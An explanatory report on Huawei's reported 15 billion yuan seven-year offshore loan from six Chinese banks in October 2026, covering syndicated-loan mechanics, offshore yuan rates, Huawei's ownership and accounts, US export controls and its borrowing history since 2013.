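# Huawei's 15 billion yuan loan of October 2026 and the financing of Chinese AI chips

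## How a large Chinese company borrows abroad

Huawei is a Chinese technology company founded in 1987 and based in Shenzhen. It makes telecom network equipment, phones, car components and, under the name Ascend, chips for training and running AI models. Huawei's *Corporate Fact Sheet* (2026) reports 213,000 employees and, for 2025, revenue of 880.9 billion yuan and a net profit of 68 billion yuan. In October 2026 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had borrowed 15 billion yuan for seven years from six Chinese banks, according to *華為傳獲中資銀行150億人民幣離岸貸款* (2026) in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. The loan is offshore, meaning it is outside mainland China's domestic credit market; banks often book such loans in Hong Kong. How unusual the loan is depends on where else Huawei could have raised the money and how banks usually lend to similar companies.

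### Who owns Huawei

A company can raise money by borrowing or by selling shares. Huawei is unlisted, so it cannot sell shares on an exchange, and its ownership would make a listing hard to arrange. Huawei says that 169,054 current and retired employees own the whole company, and that its founder, Ren Zhengfei, holds about 0.59% of the capital.

In an interview published by Huawei (2019), Jiang Xisheng, the chief secretary of its board, explained why the company's trade union holds shares on behalf of employees. Chinese law allows a limited liability company at most 50 registered shareholders, and an unlisted stock corporation at most 200. Huawei had more than 90,000 employee shareholders at the time, so the union is registered in their place as the owner of about 99% of the holding company. Employees use their own money to buy what Huawei calls virtual shares. These shares pay out part of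 the profit, and their price follows the company's net assets, but holders cannot sell them to anyone else. Employees who leave sell their shares back to the company, unless they are at least 45 and have worked there for eight years. Jiang said that Huawei did not intend to go public, and that the limit of 200 shareholders would be an obstacle if it did.

In *Who Owns Huawei?*, Balding and Clarke (2019) rejected the claim that employees own the company. They argued that employees hold at most a contractual right to share in profits, and that Huawei "may be deemed effectively state-owned" if its union works the way Chinese trade unions generally do. Jiang gave the interview in response to the paper. He said that employees pay for their shares and can lose money on them, elect the representatives who exercise the owners' rights, and would divide the assets in a liquidation. Both sides agree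 on who the registered shareholders are, but they disagree about how much a right under a private scheme is worth compared with a registered share. The claim about state ownership is the weaker part of the paper because it depends on Huawei's union working like a typical Chinese union, and Balding and Clarke wrote that they knew nothing about how the union committee governs itself.

On either reading, Huawei has to get its capital from its staff, retained profits and lenders. It is not short of cash, having reported 361.4 billion yuan of cash and short-term investments for the end of 2025, against 239.3 billion yuan of borrowings. It has also borrowed abroad before, and in 2019 Jiang put the overseas share of its bank loans at around 70%.

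### One contract, several banks

When a company wants to borrow more than any one bank is willing to risk, several banks can share the loan under a single contract. This is called a syndicated loan. The practice goes back to London in about 1968, according to the Loan Market Association's *A Guide to Syndicated Loans & Leveraged Finance Transactions* (2013), a handbook from the trade body of the European loan market. Each bank is responsible only for lending its own share, so if one fails to do so, the others don't have to make up the difference.

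The borrower first approaches banks, usually ones it already deals with, and gives one or more of them a mandate to arrange the loan. Together they write a term sheet with the amount, the price and the tenor, which is the time from signing until the last repayment is due. The arranger then invites other banks and sends them a confidential memorandum on the borrower's business and accounts, and each bank decides how much to commit. Sometimes the arranger has underwritten the loan and must lend whatever the other banks do not. If it has promised only its best efforts, the borrower may end up with less than it wanted. In a club loan, a small group of banks that know the borrower divide the sum among themselves, and the borrower may even arrange the loan itself.

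After the contract is signed, the borrower must meet certain conditions, such as producing board resolutions and legal opinions. It can then draw the money within a set period, and it typically pays a commitment fee on whatever it has not yet drawn. One bank acts as agent for the rest, passing their money to the borrower and later passing the borrower's payments of interest and principal back to them. Lenders who hold a set share of the loan must agree to any later change to the contract, and all of them must agree to changes to the most important terms, which is one reason to prefer six lenders to thirty.

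The China chapter of Chambers' *Debt Finance 2026*, written by lawyers at King & Wood, describes cross-border loans that follow international templates, mostly under Hong Kong or English law. The parties may have to register the loan with China's foreign-exchange regulator and, if a foreign institution lends for more than a year, with the state planning commission. According to the chapter, foreign banks consistently push for clauses on sanctions, corruption and money laundering, and may want the right to inspect the borrower's books. A group made up only of Chinese banks would presumably ask Huawei for fewer such terms.

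The same lawyers list limited disclosure as one advantage of a syndicated loan over a bond. This suits a private company but makes the loan hard to study. The memorandum is confidential, the fees are set out in separate side letters, and the terms reported in newspapers usually come from anonymous sources.

### Margin, benchmark and repayment

The interest rate on a syndicated loan is usually a benchmark plus a margin. The benchmark is a published market rate, and the loan's rate is adjusted to follow it, most often every one, three or six months. The margin is the extra interest the borrower pays, and it reflects the risk of lending to that borrower. Bankers quote margins in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. One basis point on 15 billion yuan is 1.5 million yuan a year.

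Suppose a company borrows 100 million yuan for four years at a benchmark of 2.00% plus a margin of 80 basis points. It pays 2.80%, or 2.8 million yuan in the first year. If the benchmark rises to 2.50%, the rate becomes 3.30%, and the margin stays where it was. The total interest also depends on how the company returns the principal. With a bullet loan it returns everything on the last day. With an amortising loan it pays in instalments, and each instalment shrinks the sum on which interest runs. If the benchmark stays at 2.00% throughout, the payments in millions of yuan are:

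| Year | Bullet: interest | Bullet: principal | Instalments: interest | Instalments: principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 | 25 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 0 | 2.1 | 25 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 0 | 1.4 | 25 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 100 | 0.7 | 25 |
| Total | 11.2 | 100 | 7.0 | 100 |

The instalment loan costs 4.2 million yuan less in interest because the company has the use of the money for an average of two and a half years instead of four. The interest rate is the same. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the tenor alone how long a borrower keeps the money. The Loan Market Association's guide puts the usual tenor of a corporate term loan at one to five years, so seven years is long, at least by European standards of 2013.

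One example of actual pricing is a loan that the African Export-Import Bank, a trade lender based in Cairo, was planning in October 2026. The bank wanted to borrow $1 billion for three years, partly in dollars and partly in offshore yuan, according to 凤凰网's *人民币融资火到非洲，10亿美元银团贷浮出水面* (2026), a Chinese news report that also relays Bloomberg's reporting. The interest rate on the dollar part was to start at 125 basis points over SOFR, the benchmark for overnight dollar borrowing. That margin would fall to 115 if the bank's credit rating improved and could rise to as much as 150 if it worsened. The yuan part was to carry a fixed rate, so offshore yuan loans may not all follow the two-part pattern of a floating benchmark plus a margin.

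### Yuan outside the mainland

China restricts the movement of money across its border, so yuan held and traded outside the mainland form a separate pool, called the offshore yuan, with its main centre in Hong Kong. Traders write CNH for offshore yuan and CNY for mainland yuan. They are the same currency, but a Hong Kong bank that runs short of yuan cannot freely bring in more from Shanghai, so the offshore pool has its own interest rates.

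Hong Kong has had a benchmark rate for offshore yuan loans, CNH HIBOR, since 2013. Under the plan in the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's notice *CNH HIBOR fixing* (2013), 15 to 18 banks active in the market would contribute rates for periods from overnight to 12 months. Mainland banks price their loans from a different rate, the loan prime rate, which stood at 3.00% for one year and 3.50% for more than five years after a cut in May 2025. Mainland institutions also get their ready cash differently, mainly by borrowing from one another and against securities, while offshore institutions have to find yuan by other routes, according to Bank of China (Hong Kong)'s *Effects of CNH Exchange Rate on Offshore RMB Interest Rate* (2015).

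The two rates can diverge sharply when offshore yuan is scarce. In January 2016 the overnight rate on offshore yuan went above 60%. BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, linked the spike to China's central bank, which was draining yuan from the offshore market to take pressure off the exchange rate. Such a spike matters little to a company with a seven-year loan unless it lasts until the loan's rate is due to reset. But the episode shows that Beijing can influence the offshore rate, even though it is a market rate.

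Dollar interest rates follow the US Federal Reserve's. When they are higher than yuan rates, as they were in October 2026, a yuan loan looks cheaper, but only a company that can both spend and earn yuan gets the full benefit. A company that needs dollars has to convert the money, then either bear the risk that the yuan rises before repayment or pay for a hedge, which tends to cancel most of the saving. Huawei is well placed to benefit because about 70% of its 2025 revenue came from China.

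### What state ownership of the banks implies

The six lenders included Bank of China, China Construction Bank and ICBC (the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China). All three are state-owned commercial banks. The Chinese state holds its controlling stakes mainly through the finance ministry and Central Huijin, a state investment company. The government has a say in who runs these banks and tells them which kinds of lending it wants more of, and lending shifts accordingly. King & Wood's lawyers report that loans to manufacturing, green projects and the digital economy grew at double-digit rates, while yuan lending as a whole grew by 6.4% and property lending shrank slightly.

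An official need not have ordered any particular loan. The three banks also have outside shareholders, must hold capital against losses, and need their own credit staff to approve loans. With property lending stagnant, a profitable company with more cash than debt would appeal even to a banker with no interest in industrial policy. Showing a political favour would require more specific evidence, such as an interest rate clearly below what similar companies pay or terms that other banks had refused.

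Some evidence suggests that one of these banks has given Huawei special treatment. Alecci (2026) reported in *ICBC helped Huawei spirit $1B out of London days after US indictment*, an investigation for the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, that ICBC's London branch readily bypassed internal checks to carry out the transfer. The transfer was not a loan, and a branch can bypass checks for an important client without instructions from head office. Still, the case makes it harder to believe that ICBC treats Huawei like any other customer.

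### AI chips and the Entity List

Bloomberg's sources connected the loan with Huawei's spending on chips for AI. An AI chip is a processor designed to multiply large tables of numbers and add up the results, which takes up most of an AI model's running time. It carries out thousands of identical simple operations at once, while a computer's main processor handles a few varied tasks at a time. An AI chip sits idle unless the numbers arrive fast enough, so manufacturers place high-bandwidth memory, which is memory in stacks, right beside it. Huawei designs its Ascend chips and relies on a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, to produce them. A chip designer generally has to pay for production and memory well before customers pay for the finished machines, which is one ordinary reason to borrow.

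US export controls also restrict what Huawei can buy. Since 16 May 2019 the company has been on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, a list of organisations to which nobody may supply US-controlled goods and technology without a licence. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), issued by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, named Huawei and 68 of its affiliates in 26 countries and territories. It required a licence for every item subject to US export rules, with a presumption that applications would be refused. The bureau cited a New York indictment that accused Huawei of supplying Iran in breach of US sanctions. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) extended the requirement to certain goods made outside the United States, so that it also covered foreign foundries that use American technology.

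Banks may still lend to Huawei under these rules. The Entity List restricts the supply of items, according to a legal note in the National Law Review, while a separate US Treasury sanctions list blocks all dealings with the people and companies on it. The Entity List doesn't stop even Huawei Global Finance (UK) Limited, one of the 68 affiliates, from taking a loan. But that company needs a licence to receive chips, tools or software subject to US export controls, however it pays for them.

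## The October 2026 loan

The reported terms of the loan all come from one Bloomberg article of 22 October 2026, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the deal. 信報財經新聞 and 观察者网's *时隔六年，华为再获150亿离岸银团贷款* (2026) relayed the article in Chinese. Bloomberg reported that Huawei had borrowed 15 billion offshore yuan for seven years from six Chinese banks, including Bank of China, China Construction Bank and ICBC. Huawei had first made exploratory contact with several multinational banks. According to Bloomberg, this was the company's first offshore syndicated loan since 2020.

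Neither report quotes Huawei or any of the banks, and no confirmation, denial or further terms had appeared by early December 2026. Unnamed sources can still be right, as an earlier Huawei loan suggests. In July 2019, TechNode's *Huawei taps domestic lenders for $1.5 billion loan* relayed a similar Bloomberg story based on a single anonymous source. *Huawei sought loan financing equivalent to $1.5 billion*, on the fan site Huawei Update, later put the completed loan at 11.7 billion Hong Kong dollars ($1.49 billion) from five Chinese banks. The match is reassuring, though both figures probably come from Bloomberg.

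The sources' account of Huawei's contacts with multinational banks doesn't establish who turned down whom. The foreign banks may have declined, asked for terms that Huawei disliked, or quoted a higher price. According to 观察者网, Huawei "ultimately still chose" the Chinese group, which makes it sound like Huawei's decision. *Huawei obtiene préstamo por US$2.300 millones de bancos estatales chinos* (Romero, 2026) goes further, describing the exploratory contacts as intense negotiations and all six lenders as state banks. But the three unnamed lenders could be Chinese banks in which the state has no controlling stake.

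The loan's dollar value appears as both $2.25 billion and $2.3 billion because of rounding. 观察者网 converted 11.8 billion Hong Kong dollars into 10.06 billion yuan. 信報's *字節跳動2300億貸款據報獲28銀行參與*, a report on a loan to TikTok's owner, ByteDance, used a rate of 7.80 Hong Kong dollars per US dollar. Together these give about 6.65 yuan per US dollar, so 15 billion yuan was worth about $2.26 billion. The rate in Huawei's 2025 annual report, 6.9906 yuan per dollar, gives only $2.15 billion because the yuan has since risen.

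### What the money is for

信報財經新聞 reported that Huawei will use the money for its soaring spending on chips for AI projects, and also for general corporate purposes. 观察者网 mentioned only general corporate purposes. Judging by the link in Romero's article, Bloomberg's headline said that Huawei got the loan "as chip spending soars", which could describe the loan's timing rather than its use. The "also" in 信報財經新聞 suggests that Bloomberg gave both purposes, but Bloomberg may have added chip spending partly as background.

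"General corporate purposes" is a stock phrase in loan contracts that lets a borrower spend the money on almost anything in the ordinary course of business, such as paying suppliers or repaying older debt. The African Export-Import Bank planned to use part of its own loan for the same purposes and to repay debts that were about to fall due, 凤凰网 reported. Huawei's earlier request for $1.5 billion was also for general corporate purposes, according to Huawei Update.

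Other outlets described the loan as a fund for developing chips. Rockweew (2026), in *Huawei obtém US$ 2,3 bilhões em empréstimo de seis bancos chineses*, presented it as money to speed up the Ascend line, and Romero called it unprecedented fuel for Huawei's Ascend division. But spending on chips can also mean buying them, which appears in a different part of a company's accounts. Developing chips means paying for engineers, design software and test runs, and most of that counts as research spending. A company that buys finished chips and memory adds them to its inventories, and they become a cost only when it sells the machines that contain them. The loan's reported purpose fits purchases at least as well as research.

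The loan is also hard to tie to any particular expense. If Huawei would have bought the same memory anyway, 15 billion yuan from the banks frees 15 billion yuan of its own money for something else. A lender can restrict the use of a loan by contract, but there is no sign in the reports that these banks did. It is therefore more useful to ask what changed in Huawei's finances in 2026.

### Terms that have not come out

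The most important missing detail is the interest rate. 观察者网 noted that Huawei had not disclosed it, and no figure from an unnamed source has appeared either. Such figures sometimes leak. In 2019, TechNode reported a margin of 130 basis points for the five-year loan before the deal was final. The names of the other three lenders and the size of each bank's share are also missing.

It is not certain which Huawei company took out the loan. 观察者网 named Huawei Technologies Co., the main operating company, as the borrower, but journalists also use that name for the whole group. For example, The Standard's *Huawei H1 profit drop quickens to 36pc on rising costs R&D spending* (2026) attributed the half-year results to Huawei Technologies, although its parent, Huawei Investment & Holding, publishes them. The loan contract could be with the operating company, the parent or an offshore subsidiary.

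This matters because a bank that lends to a subsidiary normally has a claim only on that subsidiary, unless another company in the group supports the loan. Huawei has used such support before. An older version of its debt page has a category for "intra-group guaranteed loans", which Huawei defines as loans taken by one group company and guaranteed by another. For the earlier $1.5 billion request, Huawei Update mentioned a letter of comfort from the parent, which is a written statement of support that is usually not a binding guarantee. Public information doesn't show whether the new loan has a guarantee or a letter of comfort.

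The reports don't give the repayment schedule either. If Huawei repaid the loan in seven equal yearly instalments, it would have the money for an average of four years, instead of seven if it repaid everything at the end. The reports don't make clear how much Huawei has already drawn.

Huawei's publications may eventually narrow some of these gaps. Its *Debt and Liquidity Summary* breaks down the group's borrowings by type, currency and tenor at the end of each year. A new seven-year yuan loan should shift those shares a little, but 15 billion yuan is small enough that other changes in borrowing could hide the effect.

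### The loan beside Huawei's accounts

Huawei publishes accounts because it sells bonds in China, as 杠杆财经's *上半年研发投入1213亿再创新高！华为赌未来，利润先靠边？* (2026) points out. KPMG audited the 2025 accounts, according to Huawei. The half-year report, published on 31 August 2026, is shorter and does not break down research spending by project or give details by line of business, so outsiders cannot tell from it how much Huawei spends on AI chips.

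Judging by its annual figures, Huawei seemed to have little need for a loan. The five-year summary in 华为's *2025年年度报告* shows that borrowings fell by 69 billion yuan between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Cash and short-term investments fell by 114 billion yuan, but still exceeded borrowings by 122 billion. Operations generated 127.4 billion yuan in cash in 2025, 44% more than the year before. Huawei (2026) reported research spending of 192.3 billion yuan for the year, or 21.8% of revenue.

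The first half of 2026 was much weaker. Revenue grew by 9.6% to 467.8 billion yuan, but net profit fell by 36% to 23.8 billion (李, 2026, *华为上半年营收同比增10%至4678亿，归母净利234亿，研发投入超1200亿*). Some reports instead give the profit attributable to the parent company's shareholders, which fell by 36.8% to 23.4 billion. Research spending rose by 25% to 121.4 billion yuan, or 26% of revenue.

杠杆财经 attributed the fall in profit to research spending, not to a weaker main business. That is mostly right, since research spending rose by about 24 billion yuan, twice the 12 billion yuan fall in operating profit. But 周 and 吴 (2026), in *华为2026年上半年钱花哪了？*, found other causes. The gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what Huawei sells, fell from 47.5% to 46.1%. Other income, which includes government grants and gains on asset sales, fell by 4.4 billion yuan. Yicai's *Huawei's First-Half Profit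 Falls by Over a Third on Record R&D Spending* (2026) also pointed to higher component prices.

Huawei's cash flow changed even more than its profit. Its operations brought in 31.2 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 but used 39.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Its inventories grew by 82.5 billion yuan, or 42%, in those six months, about twice their growth in 2024 and 2025 combined.

The table sets the loan against these figures.

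| Item | Billion yuan | Loan as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | 467.8 | 3.2% |
| Payments to suppliers, first half of 2026 | 425.2 | 3.5% |
| Research spending, first half of 2026 | 121.4 | 12.4% |
| Growth of inventories, first half of 2026 | 82.5 | 18.2% |
| Payouts to shareholders, first half of 2026 | 74.7 | 20.1% |
| Cash and cash equivalents, end of June 2026 | 154.9 | 9.7% |
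| Total borrowings, end of 2025 | 239.3 | 6.3% |

Huawei spent about 670 million yuan a day on research in the first half of 2026, so the loan would cover about 22 days of that spending. Even this overstates what the loan could do for research, because Huawei must fund research every year and receives the loan only once. Spread over seven years, 15 billion yuan comes to 2.1 billion a year, less than 1% of research spending at the 2026 pace. The full loan would cover six or seven days of payments to suppliers.

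### Why Huawei would borrow at all

At the end of June Huawei still had 154.9 billion yuan in cash and cash equivalents, about ten times the size of the loan, so it could have paid for anything the loan is likely to buy without borrowing. The figure of 361.4 billion yuan for the end of 2025 also includes short-term investments, so comparing the two does not show how fast Huawei's cash has shrunk.

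One reason to borrow anyway is that offshore yuan was cheap. In August 2026 a subsidiary of Shanghai Electric, an industrial manufacturer, sold a three-year offshore yuan bond at 1.8% interest, according to 金融界's *国内首单15亿元企业绿色自贸离岸债成功落地* (2026). Tencent and Baidu had also borrowed offshore yuan cheaply to fund AI a year earlier. By mid-September 2025 they had sold 23.4 billion yuan of dim sum bonds that year, which are yuan bonds issued outside mainland China, according to Bloomberg's *Tencent, Baidu Sell Record Dim Sum Bonds for Cheap Funding* (2025).

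Huawei's rate may be higher than Shanghai Electric's, since its loan runs for more than twice as long, but the rate would have to be quite bad to matter to a company of this size. If the loan cost one percentage point more than Huawei earns on its spare cash, adding all 15 billion yuan to its cash reserve would cost 150 million yuan a year, about 0.2% of its 2025 net profit. Low interest rates make the loan easy to justify, but they don't explain why Huawei took it in 2026, since borrowing in yuan was already cheap in 2025.

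Huawei may also have wanted money outside the mainland. Its revenue in China barely grew in 2025, while revenue rose by 8.8% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and by 15.7% in Asia-Pacific. 观察者网 reported that Huawei's cloud business planned to start selling computing on Ascend 950 chips abroad on 30 November 2026. That would require money for the machines. A foreign subsidiary could buy them from its Chinese parent in yuan, so the loan's currency would not be an obstacle.

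However, Huawei already takes in a lot of money abroad, about 249 billion yuan in 2025 from the three regions outside China for which it reports figures. Not all of that is spare, and Huawei has had reason to be careful about where it keeps cash. Alecci reported that it moved $1 billion out of London within days of a US indictment. Huawei might therefore keep less abroad than its sales there suggest, and borrow when it needs more. But a company can also bring the proceeds of an offshore loan back to the mainland if it meets the registration rules, so where the banks lent the money is weak evidence of where Huawei will spend it.

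The loan's long term is a better clue. At the start of 2026 Huawei had only about 10 million yuan of bank loans with an original term of a year or less. By the end of June it had 56 billion yuan, 周 and 吴 found. It had also sold three issues of very short-term commercial paper, which is debt that companies sell to investors for a few months at a time, and two issues of medium-term notes. Short loans are flexible, but the borrower soon has to repay them or renew them at whatever rate banks then charge. A seven-year loan could replace about a quarter of the 56 billion yuan, and Huawei would not have to repay or renew that part so soon.

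However, Huawei was not short of long-term credit. According to 李, it had 201 billion yuan of long-term borrowings at the end of June, more than three times its short-term loans. Seven years is also an odd term for a loan to finance inventories, which a company hopes to sell within months. It would suit equipment, long supply contracts or a stock of components that Huawei intends to keep for as long as US export controls last.

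Only one of these explanations, rising capital needs, also accounts for the timing. Huawei's operations brought in 71 billion yuan less cash than in the first half of 2025, and its payments to suppliers rose by 111 billion. The half-year report does not split inventories into components, unfinished goods and finished products, so the growth in inventories could in principle be unsold phones. 周 and 吴 think Huawei was stocking up on purpose, because unsold goods would not explain such a jump in payments to suppliers. The argument is good but not conclusive, since a company also pays for the parts of products that later fail to sell. However, cash from customers rose by 8%, which does not look like a collapse in demand. Some of the inventory growth must also come from higher prices for memory and other parts rather than larger quantities.

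That stock probably includes AI chips. Huawei had launched the Ascend 950PR by the end of June and expected to ship it in volume in the second half of the year, so it would have had to buy many of the parts beforehand. This fits what Bloomberg's sources said about chip spending, but Huawei also buys components for phones, cars and network equipment, and its accounts do not separate these from parts for AI chips.

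Huawei's need to borrow looks less pressing for two reasons. The cash shortfall may be partly seasonal, since the first half of 2025 brought in only a quarter of that year's operating cash. Huawei also paid its shareholders 74.7 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, and could have avoided borrowing by paying them a fifth less. But its staff count on these payouts as part of their income, and a cut could put them off buying more shares. A small loan at a low rate would do Huawei much less harm than a cut.

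Huawei probably borrowed to rebuild its reserves after an expensive half-year, and took the opportunity to get a long-term loan at a low rate. Its full-year accounts for 2026 will provide a partial test. If short-term loans have fallen by 15 billion yuan or more and inventories have levelled off, Huawei probably used the new loan to replace older debt. If short-term loans and inventories have both kept growing, the money more likely went to suppliers, and the reported link with chip spending would look stronger.

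## Huawei's earlier borrowing, from 2013 to 2026

For most of the 2010s, Huawei borrowed abroad mainly from foreign banks. Only two of the 27 lenders in its $1.5 billion loan of December 2017 were Chinese, according to TechGraph's late-2019 report *Huawei Technologies gauges interest among lenders for a loan up to $1.5bn*. By July 2019, all the banks in its newest offshore loan were Chinese, as they were in the October 2026 loan. The table lists the loans whose terms are at least partly public, and a dash marks each term that is not public.

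| Date | Amount | Tenor | Price over benchmark, in basis points | Lenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | $1.5 billion, in dollars and euros | 5 years | – | 20 banks, none from mainland China |
| August 2014 | $1.6 billion | 5 years | – | Chiefly European banks |
| July 2015 | $1.5 billion | 5 years | – | 25 banks, including Bank of China (Hong Kong) |
| December 2017 | $1.5 billion | – | – | 27 banks, 2 of them Chinese |
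| September 2018 | $1.5 billion | 5 years | Below 130 | 10 banks, 7 of them international |
| December 2018 | 14 billion yuan (about $2 billion), onshore | – | – | 5 Chinese banks |
| July 2019 | HK$11.7 billion ($1.49 billion) | 5 and 7 years | 130 and 160 | 5 Chinese banks |
| 2020 | HK$11.8 billion (about $1.5 billion) | – | – | – |
| October 2026 | 15 billion yuan (about $2.26 billion) | 7 years | – | 6 Chinese banks |

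### Borrowing from foreign banks

The loan of August 2013 was Huawei's largest overseas borrowing up to then. Huawei (2013) named all 20 banks in its press release. Six of them underwrote the whole sum: ANZ, Citi, DBS, HSBC, Standard Chartered and Sumitomo Mitsui. The other 14 included Norway's DNB and Australia's Westpac. Half the money was an ordinary term loan and half was a revolving credit facility, which lets a company draw money, repay it and draw it again up to a limit.

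One subsidiary, Huawei Tech. Investment, borrowed the money, and another, Huawei International, guaranteed the debt. The release mentions no guarantee from the main operating company in Shenzhen, so the banks seem to have accepted a claim on two of its subsidiaries. Huawei said it would use the money for general corporate purposes and to refinance existing debt. Reports of the 2026 loan also use the phrase "general corporate purposes", which in 2013 had nothing to do with AI chips.

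Huawei borrowed again in each of the next two years. In August 2014 it arranged a $1.6 billion revolving facility, its first syndicated facility mainly from European banks, according to Connectivity Business News' *Huawei seals US$1.6bn revolver* (2014). Huawei (2015) announced that 25 banks from five continents had joined its July 2015 loan, and Bank of China's Hong Kong arm was one of the 12 arrangers. Chinese banks were therefore already lending to Huawei abroad well before the United States restricted its supplies. They later became its only known offshore lenders because the foreign banks left.

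The number of foreign lenders fell from 25 in December 2017 to seven in September 2018. The September deal was a club loan, which has few lenders by design, so the drop does not necessarily mean that foreign banks had begun to retreat. The average share per bank rose from about $56 million to $150 million, which suggests that the foreign banks that took part in September were, if anything, willing to risk more on Huawei than before.

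Huawei next borrowed 14 billion yuan from five Chinese banks. Huawei Update dates the signing to December 2018, while Bloomberg's *Huawei Seeks $1 Billion in First Big Funding Test After U.S. Ban* (2019) implies that Huawei obtained the money in about January 2019. Both could be right if Huawei signed in December and drew the money in January. The loan came from mainland China's credit market and was large for Huawei at the time, equal to more than a third of the 37 billion yuan of unsecured bank loans on its books at the end of 2018. The 2026 loan is slightly larger but equals only about 6% of Huawei's borrowings at the end of 2025.

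Huawei signed the onshore loan in the same month that Canadian police arrested its chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou. The talks with the five banks had probably begun before the arrest, so the loan may not have been a response to it. A loan of that size takes time to negotiate, and Huawei's next one, in July 2019, took two months to close.

### The indictment and the money in London

On 28 January 2019 the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment accusing Huawei of fraud and of violating sanctions on Iran. Prosecutors said that Meng, the founder's daughter, had misled HSBC, one of Huawei's banks, about the company's business in Iran. HSBC was one of the six underwriters in 2013, and Meng had thanked the banks for their "trust and confidence" in that year's press release.

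HSBC had also investigated Huawei, according to Reuters' *HSBC probe helped lead to U.S. charges against Huawei CFO*. The bank looked into Huawei's links with a suspected front company in Iran in late 2016 and 2017, while it was trying to persuade the Justice Department to drop criminal charges over the bank's own sanctions violations. It found that Huawei had kept close financial ties to the company for years after supposedly selling it. Those findings helped lead to the charges against Meng.

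This gave foreign banks and Huawei reason to be wary of each other. Having Huawei as a client might bring a bank questions from US prosecutors, and the bank might then hand over what it knew about the company. Some foreign banks might therefore have stopped lending to Huawei even without the later export restrictions.

On Saturday 2 February 2019, five days after the indictment became public, managers at ICBC's London branch called nine bankers into the office to transfer $1.3 billion quickly for Huawei. The company needed to repatriate "emergency cash", according to leaked records from which Alecci reconstructed the day for the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). The bankers made the transfer within hours. One of them, Chenhu Liu, later told an internal auditor that the reason for the hurry "was probably the negative news".

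ICIJ's headline gives the sum as $1 billion, but *About the China Capital investigation* (Starkman, 2026), the overview of the investigation, puts the amount transferred at $1.3 billion. The headline figure is most likely the same sum rounded down, rather than a sign that ICBC moved less than Huawei asked for.

ICIJ says the transfer was not illegal, and Huawei has denied wrongdoing in the US case. But Alecci wrote that the branch bypassed the bank's normal procedures to satisfy its parent in Beijing, which is more serious than a local manager doing a favour for a big client. Starkman reports that nobody told the bank's financial crime unit about the transfer beforehand, and that recriminations followed inside the bank.

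The transfer, though not a loan, suggests why Huawei valued a Chinese bank in early 2019. Huawei wanted to move $1.3 billion out of London over a weekend, and ICBC did so without much argument. A bank like HSBC, which had already helped US prosecutors, would probably have asked more questions.

### The first offshore loan without a foreign bank

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List on 16 May 2019, which cut off much of its supply of American technology. Huawei's dollar bonds fell to three-month lows on the news, Bloomberg reported, and one prominent debt manager sold his holdings. About a week later Huawei was asking a small group of banks for roughly $1 billion, in US or Hong Kong dollars.

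Huawei ended up borrowing about 50% more, all of it from Chinese banks. According to Bloomberg's *Huawei Seeks $1.5 Billion Loan From Domestic Banks* (2019), this was Huawei's first recorded offshore syndicated loan without an international bank. Cindy Lam, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, said that some foreign banks could be holding back because of uncertainty over the US curbs, and that Huawei would not need them if Chinese banks lent enough.

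Foreign banks avoided lending to Huawei even though the listing did not bar them from doing so. Huawei's last known offshore loan before July 2019 dates from September 2018, before both the listing and the indictment, so it is hard to separate their effects. The fall in Huawei's bonds points to the listing, as does a comment from a Hong Kong banker at an international bank, who told TechGraph in November 2019 that "with the US ban still in place, we remain very cautious". The same banker called Huawei "a resilient credit", so fear of default was probably not the main obstacle.

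The price of the July loan supports that view. Bloomberg reported that Huawei offered 130 basis points over the Hong Kong interbank rate for five years and 160 for seven. These "all-in" prices include the banks' upfront fees as well as the margin, so the contractual margin on the five-year loan was probably a little below 130 basis points. A 0.5% fee on a five-year loan, for example, is worth about 10 basis points a year.

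A lender's margin has to cover its expected losses. Suppose a bank expects to recover 40% of its money if the borrower defaults, so that a default costs it the other 60%. At 130 basis points a year, it breaks even if the chance of default is

1.30% ÷ 0.60 ≈ 2.2% a year.

If the banks lent for profit, they must have thought the real risk was lower than this, because the price also has to cover their running costs and capital. So two months after the United States cut Huawei off from key suppliers, its Chinese lenders did not price the loan as if the company were close to failure.

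The banks did worry more about the distant future. The seven-year part paid 160 basis points a year, or 1,120 over its life, and the five-year part paid 130 a year, or 650. The banks therefore received an extra 470 basis points for lending in the sixth and seventh years. That is 235 a year, about 80% more than for each of the first five. Not all of this increase reflects doubts about Huawei, since banks usually charge more for long loans and pay more for long-term funding themselves.

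Five-year borrowing also cost more than in September 2018, though Bloomberg did not report how much more. Some of the increase must reflect the risk from the US restrictions. Some may come from weaker competition, because Huawei could no longer get foreign and Chinese banks to bid against each other.

A higher price would probably not have brought the foreign banks back. A bank that took a twentieth of a $1.5 billion loan at 130 basis points would earn about $1 million a year before costs, which is very little for a large international bank that risks being drawn into a US sanctions case. Chinese banks had less to fear from sanctions, so the price they agreed to mostly reflects the risk that Huawei would not repay. For the same reason, a low rate on the 2026 loan would be weak evidence that foreign banks had become comfortable with Huawei.

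The price of Huawei's seven-year borrowing in 2019 is the closest precedent for the unknown rate on the 2026 loan, because the term is the same and all the lenders were Chinese in both cases. At the 2019 margin of 160 basis points, Huawei would pay 240 million yuan a year on 15 billion yuan, on top of the benchmark rate. But yuan loans use a different benchmark, and Huawei's position has changed a great deal since 2019.

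### What happened to the second request

In November 2019, Huawei asked banks for up to $1.5 billion more. It again wanted to borrow for five and seven years, at about the same prices as in July, and hoped to complete the deal by the end of the year. Huawei Update reported that the loan could be in Hong Kong dollars, US dollars or euros.

The mood had improved a little. The US government had just extended by 90 days a reprieve that let American firms sell to Huawei, and Microsoft had received a licence to supply it with mass-market software. Huawei's revenue for the first nine months of 2019 was up 24.4%. The Hong Kong banker quoted earlier said his bank was no longer giving "a straight 'No' like last time". A banker at a Chinese bank thought Huawei might not need international lenders.

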